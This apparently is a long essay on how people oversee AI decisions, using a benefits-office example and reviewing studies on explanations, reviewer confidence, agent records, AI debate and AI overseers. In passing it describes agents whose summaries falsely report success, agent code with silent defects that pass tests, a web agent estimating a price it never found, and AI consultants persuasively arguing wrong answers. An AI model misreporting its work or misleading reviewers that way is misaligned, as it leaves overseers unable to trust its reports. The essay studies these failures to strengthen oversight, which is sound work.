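Students who read the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the model more persuasive, students would have corrected fewer of its wrong answers. These students were also the only group to do better than the model, although they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

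A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question line by line, but have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they used different AI models for the two tasks, and the quality of the explanations may also have differed. They didn't collect confidence ratings in this experiment, so we don't know whether confidence rose as much as accuracy did. Benefit files consist mostly of words and numbers, so they are more like the logic questions than the puzzles.

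*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) also gives favourable evidence. In this experiment, software that was right 75% of the time recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, and 131 students then chose between them. For half the missions, the students saw little of the software's reasoning. For the other half, graphs showed how it had calculated each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and which route conditions it had considered. If it had overlooked rain, for instance, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the graph, so the students could find the mistake by comparing the two.

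With the graphs, the students were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones because they accepted more of the right ones. The share of wrong ones they rejected did not detectably change. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be fewer false alarms and just as many misses. The students also decided faster with the graphs and found the work less demanding.

The students' ability had improved, but they had also become more willing to agree with the software. Signal detection theory implies that an office whose reviewers changed in the same way could use some of the improvement to detect more errors, by having them flag refusals on weaker evidence. Unlike benefits reviewers, however, the students had the help of being told after each mission whether they and the software had been right. Nobody asked the students how confident they were, so the experiment can't show how the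 graphs affected their calibration.

Half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones, and the labels brought no overall benefit.

### Flawed reasons and a confident tone

Written reasons can contain mistakes, which a reviewer may notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture with a short scenario, an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgement, and whether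 they would trust the system to make similar ones.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

If reports of faults in sound reasoning count as false alarms, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. Missing steps may be harder to notice because the reader has to work out what the argument needed, whereas contradictions and invented details appear in the text. Missing steps were also the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six AI models. In a benefit refusal, the equivalent would be "Income is over the limit, so the application fails", with no mention of where the income figure came from.

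People who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as the 3.23 from people who had read sound reasoning. Those who spotted an error gave it an average of 1.99. People who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for errors, so this doesn't prove that spotting one lowered their trust.

The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged versions and "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident ones. The share of people who reported an error was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Average trust barely changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively. A manager who surveyed these people about their trust in the system would not have learned that the wording had made them less critical.

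Those three percentages are too low to be averages over the flawed reasoning alone, so they seem to include the sound reasoning. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, because a confident tone might make people less willing to object to anything. That would still be bad for the households concerned, since a reviewer who is reluctant to object will also miss more unjustified refusals.

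Park and colleagues asked directly about errors, which probably made people more careful than they would be at work. They also asked about trust in the system rather than people's confidence in their own answers, so we still don't know whether a confident tone makes reviewers surer of the refusals they wrongly approve.

### What an explanation leaves out

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured confidence and separated what an explanation states from what readers infer. They showed 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little about machine learning, four explanations of a model that predicts disease risk. The explanations were a bar chart of feature importance, which ranks the inputs by how much the model relies on them, a map of how the prediction changes with two measurements, a counterfactual, and the model's complete formula or decision tree.

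For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Only one of the statements could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, the bar chart shows that blood glucose has the most influence on the model's predictions, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk. "Cannot infer" was therefore the right answer to a statement about the direction of that effect.

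On the statements that the explanation settled, accuracy was 85% for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the full model. With all four explanations, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly. Average confidence was 72 and average accuracy was about 64%, so if one reads the ratings as percentages, people were only about 8 points too confident.

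People did much worse on what the explanations left out. Accuracy was 39% for the counterfactual and lower for the other three, but average confidence was still 67, so people were overconfident by at least 27 points. Those who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer", although the difference was detectable only for the bar chart and the full model.

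Part of that reversal may come from the answer options. A person who is unsure will tend to choose "cannot infer" and give a low confidence rating, even though that answer is right. The comparison is also between different people, so it doesn't show that any one person was more confident when wrong. But the finding of overconfidence holds despite both points. The explanations people found easiest to understand, the map and the bar chart, were also among those from which they most often drew unsupported conclusions.

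A benefits reviewer could make the same mistake with a chart that shows income as the main reason for a refusal. The chart doesn't show that the software had the correct income, or that place of birth had no influence, since the software may have used it indirectly in its assessment of proof of address. If she approves the refusal with 95% confidence because "it was all about income", much of that confidence rests on assumptions the chart doesn't support.

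### Explaining a discriminatory system

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested how far true but irrelevant detail can hide discrimination. They built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the American bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time. This is worse than predicting a pass for everyone, which would be right 94.8% of the time, but it sounds impressive without that comparison.

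The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only who had made the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and test scores and a few similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model worked.

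People who saw everything agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed it more often when it was wrong, and trusted it more than the group who saw least. In that group, 12 of 28 people remarked on a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule. The extra charts seem to have made it look as if the model used grades and scores, which it ignored. So explanations have to be about what produced the decision, as well as accurate.

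Better charts can make discrimination easier to see. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied 818 people who saw a model's loan decisions. In most versions, the model favoured men. The seven examples included a man and a woman whose other listed details were identical, but only one of them got the loan. This pair gave participants the comparison that is missing from the birthplace file.

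People scored an average of 39 on comprehension when charts stated the direction and size of each feature's effect, and 23 when they had to work these out themselves. People who understood the biased model better saw more bias in it and trusted it less. Making an unclear chart more explicit increased both comprehension and perceived bias, and making the model fairer increased trust.

That suggests people were responding partly to the model's real behaviour. But the researchers could also raise trust by redesigning the chart so that people noticed less bias, even though the model was just as biased. Kaufman and colleagues measured how biased people thought the model was, not how sure they were of this.

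A more direct approach is to tell people how biased the system is. In the parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 48 people decided whether to grant parole to fictitious prisoners. They worked alone and with an AI's recommendations, in either order. In a further condition, they also saw a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Average confidence barely changed with either the recommendations or the charts, and accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout.

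Participants had no good reason to become more confident. The researchers had made the recommendations right half the time and generated the charts at random, so participants could not use either to tell which decisions were wrong. Genuine information about bias might change confidence, but a chart of it would describe the system in general, and a reviewer would still have to find out whether bias had affected the file under review.

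The paper's main claim is that the charts made people fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white prisoners was 27 points when participants decided alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the charts. However, each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. Participants who treated both groups alike and were right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points after 8 decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32. Before the experiment, the researchers concluded from a simulation that the unequal numbers of decisions wouldn't matter, but the gaps they found are close to those expected by chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fairness charts change behaviour.

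### Whether people check the explanation

Explanations can only help if people read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

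The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well, but the timings also suggest that people often skimmed. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. They took a little over half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed, and it had agreed with them in every case with the hidden instruction.

Skipping an explanation for something you already believe can be sensible. These participants still improved from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate. But all of a benefits reviewer's misses are refusals where she agreed with the software. If reviewers behave like these participants, they will read explanations least carefully on the files where a closer look would have prevented a miss.

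In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) designed explanations that should have exposed the system's errors. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited an office job, using each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected each score. The charts for the inaccurate scores were also wrong. One showed an applicant's above-average final grade and fluent English lowering her score. Anyone who compared the chart with her CV could have seen that this made no sense.

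The researchers expected such a clash to surprise people and lead them to reject the score. People did find the wrong scores more unexpected than the accurate ones, and greater surprise was associated with less trust, but the charts didn't add to this effect. The charts made little difference to people's ratings when scores were accurate, but when scores were wrong, people who saw a chart stayed closer to them than people who didn't. They also said they understood the system better. The result held when the researchers allowed for participants' experience as recruiters.

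These scores were too harsh, as a wrong refusal is, so the finding is a concern for a benefits office. It also shows the limits of making an explanation checkable, because the chart seems to have made the score more convincing even though the evidence against it was on the same page. One reason may be that the chart summarized each qualification, so people could rely on the summary instead of the CV. Citing a particular line of the CV might have led more of them to check it, but the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't measure participants' confidence in their own ratings.

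### Choosing an explanation and testing it before use

An explanation should improve calibration when it looks different for unjustified decisions than for justified ones, and when the reviewer can see the difference by checking it against something the software didn't produce. The payslip and the bank statement allow this check, but a second summary from the same software doesn't, because it may repeat the mistake. The check must also be quick enough that the reviewer does it even when she already agrees with the decision. An explanation of a single file can't reveal discrimination between groups unless it comes with other cases to compare.

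An office can test a proposed explanation on files with known answers before giving it to everyone. It should compare at least three versions: no explanation, the proposed one, and a vague but polished one that contains nothing about the case. The vague version shows how much of any rise in confidence comes from reassurance alone. Each reviewer should see all three versions, each on different files, with the versions rotated so that every file appears equally often with each. Unlike the puzzle experiment, this design separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of looking at the same file again.

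After the office plants an error, it should have the software generate the explanation. A person who writes the explanation knows where the error is and may make it too easy to find. Suppose the results for 100 unjustified and 100 justified refusals per version are as follows.

| | No explanation | Vague explanation | Figures with page references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified refusals flagged | 60 | 58 | 75 |
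| Justified refusals flagged | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 74% | 74% | 82.5% |
| Average confidence | 76% | 84% | 85% |
| Share of approvals that are right | 69% | 68% | 78% |

Both explanations raise confidence by about the same amount, so an office that only asked its reviewers how sure they felt would think the two explanations equally good. Reviewers given the page references are 2.5 points overconfident, about the same as without an explanation. Reviewers given the vague version are 10 points overconfident and catch no more of the unjustified refusals than they do without an explanation.

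The office should still be cautious about the size of the gain. With 100 unjustified refusals per version, a rise from 60 to 75 detections is compatible with a true improvement of about 2 to 28 percentage points. Ten reviewers who each check 20 files per version would produce the 200 verdicts in each column. This would take each reviewer about 15 hours if a file takes 15 minutes. The office should then try the better version on files with its usual share of errors.

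The office can also check what reviewers think they have learned from the explanation. The paired statements that Xuan and colleagues used are easy to adapt for this. On a few files, the office can ask reviewers to judge one statement that they can settle from the explanation, such as "The software counted a payment from a former employer as income", and one that they can't, such as "The software would have made the same decision if the applicant had been born here". Reviewers should be able to answer "cannot tell" and should rate their confidence each time. If many give a confident yes or no to the second statement, the office should state this limit in the explanation and run the test again.

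## Reviewing work too long or too specialised to check in full

So far, the reviewer in the benefits office has been able to read the whole file. Suppose the office now gives its applications to an AI agent, a program that works through a long task by itself. The agent requests documents, reads bank statements, looks up the applicant's address history, calculates the income and writes the refusal, leaving a 30-page record. In another case, the refusal depends on how foreign tax law treats a share in a family firm, so the reviewer couldn't assess the evidence even if she read every page. In both cases, she has to base her verdict on a sample of the steps, a summary, or an argument that someone presents to her.

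Suppose the agent takes 40 steps to reach each refusal, and one refusal in five contains a single wrong step that makes it unjustified. The reviewer recognises a wrong step whenever she looks at it. The table shows what happens to 100 refusals, 80 of them sound, if she approves every refusal in which she finds no wrong step.

| What she relies on | Refusals she approves | Sound refusals among them | Confidence this justifies |
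|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary, which always reports success | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Ten steps picked at random | 95 | 80 | 84% |
| Thirty steps picked at random | 85 | 80 | 94% |
| An argument that would convince her of 90% of sound refusals and 60% of unjustified ones | 84 | 72 | 86% |

Checking ten steps takes effort, but finding nothing wrong should raise her confidence by only 4 points, and only if she picked the steps at random. If she checks the sums because they are easiest, and the agent's mistakes are all in its reading of documents, she knows no more than she did after reading the summary. The percentages in the last row are invented, but an argument, like an explanation, helps only if it is harder to make for an unjustified refusal than for a justified one.

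### Code that passes its tests

Programmers already review agents' work in this way, because an agent can write code faster than they can read it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to run a set of automatic tests before handing in the code, and the researchers warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made the tests fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke a written requirement but passed the tests. One such program, meant to total a member's charges, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

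Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the final code met all the requirements. They answered 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Ratings from failures alone can't show overconfidence, so they need to be compared with the ratings from the 28 successes.

| | First three tasks | Last three tasks |
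|---|---|---|
| Silent defects fixed | 10 of 36 | 18 of 35 |
| Average confidence when fixed | 4.30 | 4.22 |
| Average confidence when not fixed | 4.12 | 3.94 |

Participants were more confident when they had fixed the defect, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 of a point, so a manager who saw a confidence rating of 4 would have learned very little about whether the code worked.

The figures don't show that participants were overconfident in general. Silent defects affected only a third of the tasks, and participants couldn't know which third. If they got all the other tasks right, their final code was correct in 171 of 214 cases, or 80%. Someone who wrote "80% sure" every time would then have been perfectly calibrated over the whole session without giving any warning of the 43 failures. Participants lacked metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when they were right than when they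 were wrong.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after). Practice may explain part of the improvement. Either way, confidence and accuracy came closer together mainly because participants found more defects.

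Time separated successes from failures much better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference overstates the extra time spent checking. An office that used time as a warning sign would have the same problem, because a reviewer who has found an error also has to write it up.

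Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. These ratings averaged 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for the rest, a wider gap than for confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Again, finding the defect may have made them feel thorough. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own reviews with each other, because people who generally rated themselves more thorough didn't detectably spend longer or run more tests than others.

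Participants relied on the automatic tests alone in only six of the 71 cases. In 23 others, they did something too general to expose the defect, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 cases they tested for a specific risk, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread that evidence five times and failed to complete the repair four times. They fixed the other 26 defects, and two more without a targeted test.

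These numbers may explain why confidence stayed high after a failure. Most people had done some checking, and a check that finds nothing is reassuring whether or not it could have found the defect. With the refunds, the useful test was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. Participants had to ask what might be wrong with this particular program to think of that test. A benefits reviewer can likewise be reassured by confirming that the agent added up the income correctly, without asking whether each payment belongs in the total.

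Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but the beginners weren't correspondingly less confident. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, the pattern is a concern wherever an agent produces work that its reviewer couldn't have done herself.

A visible failure may briefly make people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, from one that 8% of participants fixed to one that 75% fixed, so the overall success rate is weak evidence about other programs.

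### A clearer record of the agent's steps

Each of those programs was a single function that a programmer could read in full. An agent that searches the web leaves a much longer record of pages, screenshots and decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how people review such records, using an agent called Magentic-UI.

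One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The information was in the record, but participants found it long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements plus a list of the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. The reasons participants gave for approving wrong answers are more useful. They often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can sensibly decide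 to look up a price on the official website and then copy the wrong line, and a flowchart of its plan won't show the mistake.

The researchers then built a new display around the checklist, with links to the relevant parts of the record. In the third study, 12 new participants checked four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the following counts.

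| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers approved | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when approving a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct verdicts out of 48, because people raised two fewer false alarms. The detection rate stayed at 54%.

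The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were noticeably less sure when they approved a wrong answer than when they approved a right one, so a low rating was a useful warning. With the new display, that difference disappeared. An office that sent its reviewers' least confident approvals to a colleague would have benefited somewhat from the ratings with the original display, but probably not with the new one.

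The green ticks on the checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts where the answer was clear, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

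Twelve people are too few to establish much of this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of the new display | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
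| Confidence when approving a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new display might have improved accuracy a great deal or made it worse. It probably saved time, but the results are also consistent with no saving. The rise in confidence on misses could be negligible or huge, because it was measured on only 11 misses with each display. One person answering 7 instead of 1 would have moved an average by more than half a point. All the participants worked for the same large technology company. The study is a good reason to measure confidence when testing a new display, but it is too small to show what a particular display will do.

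### One advocate or two

When a reviewer lacks the expertise to judge the evidence, a better record won't help her much. Researchers studying the oversight of advanced AI have tested whether she can decide by listening to arguments. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the reviewer can question it. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the reviewer, called the judge, decides between them. In the benefits office, one program would argue that the family firm's profits count as the applicant's income, and the other that they don't. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so the judge can rely on each side to expose the other's mistakes.

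Early tests used people as the advocates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The advocates had read the stories and could reveal short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with one person. When the language model GPT-4 argued instead, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, with no detectable difference between them.

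GPT-4 seems to have argued for wrong answers too unconvincingly for the comparison to be informative. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge in 40% of cases. A more persuasive AI would presumably mislead more people, so the 2023 result is no reassurance about current systems.

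Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured calibration before and after each procedure. Their participants, half of whom were sceptical about vaccines and masks, judged factual claims about COVID-19. They rated each claim true or false with a confidence from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then rated the claim again. There were 448 sessions with one copy and 448 with two.

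The researchers report Brier scores, where lower is better. The last row of the table adds the score that people would have got by writing their group's actual accuracy on every claim.

| | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Brier score | 0.266 | 0.335 | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Score for the same rating every time | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.233 | 0.210 |

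Debate improved the score by 0.041. More than half of the gain came from people being right more often, and the rest from confidence ratings that matched their accuracy better. Consultancy worsened the score by 0.069, almost entirely because people's confidence ratings became much more misleading, while their accuracy stayed about the same. They would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

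Debate helped, but it didn't make individual ratings dependable. Judges who had heard a debate still scored worse than if they had rated every verdict 70%. Their ratings contained more miscalibration than useful information about which verdicts were right.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is weakened by the way participants were selected. Everyone did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. They started the debates with about the same accuracy and Brier score as the consultancy group, so they evidently didn't know more about the claims. But they had already practised, and they may have been better at weighing arguments. The evidence that participants improved over the course of each debate is therefore stronger than the evidence that debate works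 better than consultancy.

A newer experiment avoids this problem because each person judged only one claim under one procedure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about science and technology that few people know much about. For one claim, participants decided whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded some research and lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the arguments.

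| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Average confidence before (0 to 100) | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| Average confidence after (0 to 100) | 73.4 | 67.9 |

If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, debate reduced overconfidence from 17 points to 10, while consultancy, which uses a single advocate, increased it from 6 to 25. Confidence rose after both procedures, but accuracy rose only after debate. In the debates, 21% of people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. After consultancy, the figures were 20% and 23%.

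The debate group started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. With groups of this size, the difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance. The gain within the debate group is better established. Still, people who are right 58% of the time when guessing would make them right 50% of the time aren't ready to supervise alone.

### Verdicts close to certainty

An office would most like to rely on the verdicts its reviewers feel surest about. Carro and colleagues tested whether such verdicts are more accurate by pooling judgements that people made after reading a debate. Overall, 61% were right. Of those made with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right, and the figure for the rest works out at about 56%. High confidence was therefore informative, but only 28% of the judgements reached that level, and a quarter of those were wrong.

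If the office let these confident verdicts stand and sent the rest to an expert, the expert would get 72 cases out of 100, and about seven wrong verdicts would go unchecked. An office that took "85" to mean 85% or more would expect at most four. Whether seven is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

Judges in the other experiments were also overconfident when they were most sure. In the 2023 debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time, while those who were less than 90% sure tended to be underconfident. Rahman and colleagues also found that overconfidence was greatest when judges were more than 80% sure, after both debate and consultancy.

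Some judges became certain too early. Michael and colleagues found that a quarter of the debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer had ended after one round, when the judge had heard two opening statements but neither advocate had replied to the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. A small penalty for each extra round encouraged judges to stop, much as a backlog of files would.

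Taking confidence into account helped little when combining several people's verdicts. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted judges into 72 groups of three. A simple majority vote was right for 45 groups, and a vote that gave more weight to the more confident members was right for 47.

### Confirmation bias

People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A reviewer who checks only part of the work is especially prone to it, because she chooses which part to check and when to stop.

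The supersonic flight experiment shows how this can distort confidence. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. After the debate, people who had started with the true statement were right on 70% of the specific claims, with an average confidence of 66. Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among those who had started with the false statement, but their average confidence afterwards was slightly higher than the first group's, at 70.

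Doing their own research doesn't necessarily help reviewers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and told them it was usually but not always right. Participants could then check the answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to do it. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. One likely reason is that people search for the words in the answer and find pages that use them. A benefits reviewer who looks up the legal rule cited in a refusal may confirm that the rule exists but never look for the exception that applies.

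In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had half of 192 participants read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the experiment found no overall advantage. The model was right on three quarters of the questions, so an improvement limited to its errors would raise overall accuracy only modestly. The effect would be smaller still in an office where 5% of refusals are unjustified, though those are the refusals on which the office needs reviewers to improve.

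This affects how to read the favourable results for debate. In consultancy, the researchers make the advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a person who always agrees with the advocate is right 50% of the time. A person who always agrees with software that makes 5% errors is right 95% of the time. A procedure can therefore beat consultancy without being any better than accepting whatever a good system produces. Recchia and colleagues argue that new procedures should have to beat this kind of deference.

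Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case, and it is useful as one. Oversight exists for the cases in which the system is wrong, and consultancy shows how a persuasive system affects people in those cases. Of Rahman's participants who began with the right answer and then faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 49% kept the right answer. To estimate how a procedure would affect an office's total errors, the test needs a system that is right about as often as the office's own.

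### AI systems as overseers

An office with more agent records than its reviewers can check may be tempted to have a second AI check them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models in this role. Each had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that were supposed to meet several requirements, such as low prices and good service. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and in those cases the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much detail the accompanying record gave about the checks the recommending system had supposedly made.

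The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, even when the record falsely stated that someone had verified the requirement at issue. But more detailed records led some models to reject more correct recommendations. In the worst case, a model's false alarm rate rose from 58% with no record to 96% with the most detailed one. In signal detection terms, that model became more likely to flag recommendations but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

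If an AI overseer with that record checked 1,000 refusals, 50 of them unjustified, it would flag all 50 along with 912 of the 950 justified ones. Only about one flag in 19 would be right, and the reviewers would have almost as many files to read as before. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced the false alarms, which suggests that much of the problem came from how the evidence was laid out. The extra detail barely affected the two most advanced models in the test. Chen and colleagues also used errors that were visible in the evidence, so the near-perfect detection rate may not carry over to errors that an agent's record leaves out.

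AI judges didn't benefit from debate as reliably as people did. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The confidence of AI judges was also a weak guide to their accuracy. The researchers put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on panels and instructed some of them to start from a false belief. After a debate, copies that held the right answer against the majority of their panel reported an average confidence of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 78.7 for copies that held the wrong answer against the majority. The false beliefs were artificial, and a model that reaches a wrong answer by itself might express more doubt. But a difference of less than three points is too small for an office to use in deciding which of an AI overseer's verdicts a person should check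 again.

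## Ways to bring confidence closer to accuracy

Suppose a reviewer writes "85%" on each of 100 files and is right on 75 of them. If the office persuades her to write "75%" instead, she becomes perfectly calibrated but still makes 25 mistakes. If the office helps her get ten more files right, her 85% becomes accurate. She could also learn to recognise which of her verdicts are less reliable. She might then write "90%" on 50 files and be right on 45, and write "60%" on the other 50 and be right on 30. She would still make 25 mistakes, but 20 of them would be in the files she rated 60%, which a colleague can recheck.

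Each of these changes would reduce her calibration error to zero. So if an office reads that a method "improves calibration," it still has to find out whether reviewers caught more errors, became better at recognizing which verdicts to doubt, or only reported lower confidence.

### Judging the file before seeing the decision

In independent-first review, the reviewer records her own verdict, reason and confidence before she sees the software's decision. She gives a final verdict after seeing it. This is meant to help her read the evidence with an open mind and have her own answer to compare with the software's. If the benefits office sends her only refusals, she knows the software's decision before she opens the file, so the office would need to mix in applications that the software approved.

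*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the procedure on trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random.

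A group of 72 people answered before seeing an AI's recommendation and could then change their answers. Another 76 people saw the recommendation from the start. Half the recommendations were misleading, and the two groups differed a good deal on those.

| Misleading advice only | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Answers that copied the advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
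| Confidence error | 0.419 | 0.493 |
| Overconfidence | 0.170 | 0.320 |
| Average confidence when right | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.633 | 0.648 |

The confidence error is the average gap between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Answering first reduced overconfidence from 32 points to 17.

Overconfidence fell because the students who answered first were right more often, and hardly at all because they were better at recognizing when they were wrong. As the last two rows show, students in both groups were about 77% sure when they were right and 63–65% sure when they were wrong. Average confidence works out to about 70% in one group and 69% in the other. With this procedure, a manager would have fewer mistakes to find, but low confidence ratings would be no more useful for finding them.

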